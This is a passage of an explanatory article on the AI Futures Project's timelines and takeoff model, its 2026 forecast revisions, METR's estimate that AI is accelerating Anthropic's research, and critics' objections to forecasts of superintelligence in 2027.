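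The last stage, from AI research to other kinds of work, has the least support. The model places TED-AI a certain number of steps above SAR, each as large as the gap between a median and a top researcher. It therefore uses skill at AI research as a proxy for skill at nearly all remote work. Kwa listed the number of steps among the parameters that could lengthen the time from AC to superintelligence beyond six and a half years.

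### The August 2026 revision

In the original version, a better training method improved the company's AI immediately, but a real company must first train a new system with it. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth would take about a week, far too short for a long training run. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading system's training run explicitly, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden had tested a similar change a year earlier, using part of the software progress to shorten training runs, and their broad conclusions held.

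The authors also reconsidered research taste after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised both of his estimates, and Halstead set his for the first time. Kokotajlo left his unchanged because they were already high or close to the others. The last column of this table gives a rough calculation of the value of b implied by each pair of estimates, with all other parameters at Lifland's December 2025 medians.

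| Author | Taste slope | Top researcher's value per experiment, relative to the median | Approximate b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Lifland, after | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

On these figures, the authors' disagreement about taste is enough to decide whether the median case has a taste-only singularity.

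Halstead said P-Zero had found, in preliminary results, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research taste in tasks with verifiable answers. P-Zero does not appear to have published the evaluation by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet check how hard the tasks were or who the experts were. Before release, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Both findings could be true, since a researcher's job involves much more than choosing well on tasks with verifiable answers.

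Other tests of taste measure proxies for it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures how well AI agrees with experienced safety researchers about research proposals on which those researchers agree with each other. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gain citations. Neither measures value per experiment, which the model needs. A test that scores agreement with humans also cannot show how far AI has surpassed them.

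## The forecasts, their revisions in 2026 and the test of November 2026

Each author publishes both the model's forecast under their own parameter estimates and an all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts the model's forecast for what the model leaves out.

### The December 2025 forecasts

With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for an Automated Coder (AC) was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. In the AI Futures Project's launch post, he said his main reason was that the model probably contains undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the AI 2027 timelines model and was later glad he did. The model also assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, and he worried that a data shortage could slow progress if AI-generated data prove a poor substitute.

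Lifland adjusted the model's takeoff forecast to be faster. He raised the probability of getting from AC to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He made most of the second change to account for the automation of hardware and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move into research that needs less compute. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's. His AC median was a year and a half later than the model's, so his adjustments shortened the gap between the AC and TED-AI medians by about three years.

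Kokotajlo kept the model's AC median of late 2029. His intuition was that an AC could not be more than five years away, because deep learning had overcome one supposed limit after another, but he suspected that this intuition was wrong and mostly deferred to the model. Two limits still seemed plausible to him, the inability to keep learning on the job and the need for enormous amounts of data, but he doubted that AI had to overcome either to automate AI research. Because some private information favored earlier dates and caution favored later ones, he left the median alone and widened the distribution. He gave a 9% chance to dramatic acceleration by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance to no artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. For takeoff, he moved some probability from slow outcomes to fast ones.

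Several newspapers reported these forecasts as a retreat from a prediction that AI would transform the world in 2027. The authors objected that the articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year comes well before its median, so the comparison exaggerated the change. Some articles also attributed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo, when they reflected Lifland's view. Still, both forecasters' medians for TED-AI moved substantially later between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

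### The revisions of April and August 2026

During 2026 the authors reversed most of that delay. The table gives their median AC dates, with 80% intervals where they published them in figures.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025, model output | Late 2029 | Late 2030 | |
| December 2025, all things considered | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) | |
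| April 2026, all things considered | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026, all things considered | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, not mid-2032, and does not explain the difference. In the meantime, the authors had linked to forecasts dated 26 January, so a small revision that month may account for it.

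The April change came mainly from METR's time horizons. METR had released a new version of its measurements with a faster trend, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he required for an AC from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or some six months at his new rate, so the lower requirement accounts for perhaps a third of his shift and faster progress for the rest. The authors also noted that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached an annualised revenue of $2.5 billion nine months after release. They gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting automated research even sooner.

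The authors could also check the AI 2027 scenario's dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue, compute and uplift. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were far behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%.

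The result depends on the averaging method. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but the authors preferred to average by category. The result also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the old model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken line in the widely shared graph.

By August the overall estimate was 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project calculated that at 75% an AC would arrive in mid-2027. AI R&D uplift lagged far behind most of the other measures, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. The scenario had done less well on politics, since it predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026 and this had apparently not happened.

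In August Kokotajlo started from the model's AC date, narrowed the distribution slightly because the three ways of dating an AC agreed, and moved the date one month earlier to allow for the scenario check. Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, lowered the model's probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Halstead worried, among other things, that AI's judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit its usefulness as a coder.

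The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. The project's earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, although some authors had been assuming none. Comparisons with earlier forecasts are therefore slightly unreliable.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Less than three months later, new evidence appeared on AI R&D uplift, a measure on which reality had seemed well behind AI 2027. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free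 use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. It may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

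METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but was substantially uncertain about this. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it too. Publishing that evidence would therefore not necessarily strengthen the case.

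Unreleased models made a large difference to the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic's internal models continue the steeper line. This rules out the reading, still possible from public models alone, that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was surprised mainly that others were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x with the release of Claude Opus 5.5.

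Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a separate early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that review.

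### The model's failure and the new forecasts

The AI Futures Model predicts how much AI speeds up progress, which allowed a comparison with METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimates imply an AI-driven speedup of 1.7x. This is consistent with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of those from August, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November 2026. The 1.7x estimate also put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure.

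The same calculation gives about 1.2x at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4x at the top. With the 1.4x figure for all developers, the AI-driven part would be about 1.3x. The model's failure is therefore only as certain as METR's central estimate. The mistake was also common. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, whose view of the pace had influenced Kokotajlo's August parameters, had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026.

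For AI to speed up overall progress by 1.7x, it would have to speed up researchers' work by much more, because experiment compute limits how much extra labour can help. In a model by Greenblatt, researchers would need to work about seven times as fast to speed up overall progress by 1.6x.

The authors first responded by discarding every run that did not match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026, leaving the model and its parameter ranges unchanged. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is February 2027. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 makes the SAR date later, because most runs that reach 1.7x by November climb more steeply than from 1.2x to 1.7x in those six months.

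Filtering is a sensible way to update a model on new evidence, but here it relies on runs that the authors had thought very unlikely three months earlier. Filtering can find which parameter values would explain the speedup, but if the real cause is missing from the equations, it will keep runs that produce the speedup for some other reason.

The authors therefore compared the result with several simpler methods.

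| Method | SAR date |
| --- | --- |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in extra uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
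| Extending staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The taste, task and labour methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their forecasts could be too late. The labour method's forecast could instead be too early, because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can keep accelerating without more compute, which is one of the main points in dispute. Most of these results use data from the same company over the same short period, so they do not independently confirm each other.

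All the authors now expect an SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. Lifland's forecast changed the most. In August he gave even odds of an AC by January 2030, and by November he thought the more demanding SAR would probably arrive in 2027. The authors called METR's report the biggest influence and argued that AI companies should pause or substantially slow their work.

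They reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. They considered different parameters and changes to the equations. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns how the model treats coding by AI that is close to an AC.

Halstead had warned that AI progress could be unusually fast in 2026 because of a rumoured backlog of gains from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and that the model took little account of this backlog. If METR's attribution is right, however, such gains explain only a small part of the acceleration.

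The second clue is that Lifland and colleagues corrected for Mythos Preview when they estimated how fast coding uplift was growing. If Anthropic was on a new, faster trend, the correction removed some of the evidence for it. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the uncorrected doubling time of two months would have put the AC in spring 2027 instead of May 2028.

### Objections to the new forecasts

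Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but later had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR played down the growth of experiment compute. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but did not rule out experiment compute as a major cause. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has almost certainly given its researchers more compute for experiments, because a company has good reason to do so when its researchers become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, experiment compute growing at twice its usual rate would give an overall speedup of 1.24x with no extra help from AI.

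This weakens METR's attribution only slightly on its own. If total progress doubled and extra compute supplied a factor of 1.24, a factor of about 1.6 remains unexplained, close to the 1.7x that the AI Futures team used. Compute matters far more if the true acceleration is nearer the 1.4x for all developers, because then only about 1.1x remains. It is also debatable how to count compute that a company added because AI had made its researchers more productive.

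Tadepalli's second argument is that a large AI-driven speedup would have implausible implications. In October, staff reported in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack that the latest model made them 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra and Tadepalli had both used them to show that AI alone could explain the acceleration. Tadepalli now finds even a sevenfold speedup implausible because, by his calculation, it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best models.

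OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice. The median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. This question is better than asking people to estimate a speedup multiple, because it makes them consider what they would sacrifice. But the comparison is with GPT-5.2, so the answer excludes any speedup that model already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may gain less from AI than Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects that the true uplift was higher than the survey implies, but not by much.

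Competition among the companies provides some indirect evidence about whether better internal AI is the main thing driving progress. If it were, Tadepalli argues, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Its newest Gemini models have instead caught up on public benchmarks after lagging well behind six months earlier, while its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic and OpenAI may still lead with their unreleased models, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how incomplete a picture public models can give of a company's internal capabilities.

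His most important objection for the TED-AI forecast is that METR measured only progress towards automating AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI research may soon be automated. They doubt that superintelligence will soon follow, because AI would need data from other fields that it cannot get by doing more AI research. METR's findings are not evidence against this view, nor do they support the AI Futures Model's rough conversion from research skill to general ability, on which its TED-AI dates depend.

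Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the opposite view of that step, expecting an SAR to build better AI and so lead quickly to TED-AI. Mowshowitz nevertheless puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures authors do, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had already argued for scepticism about such self-improvement in September, before METR's report.
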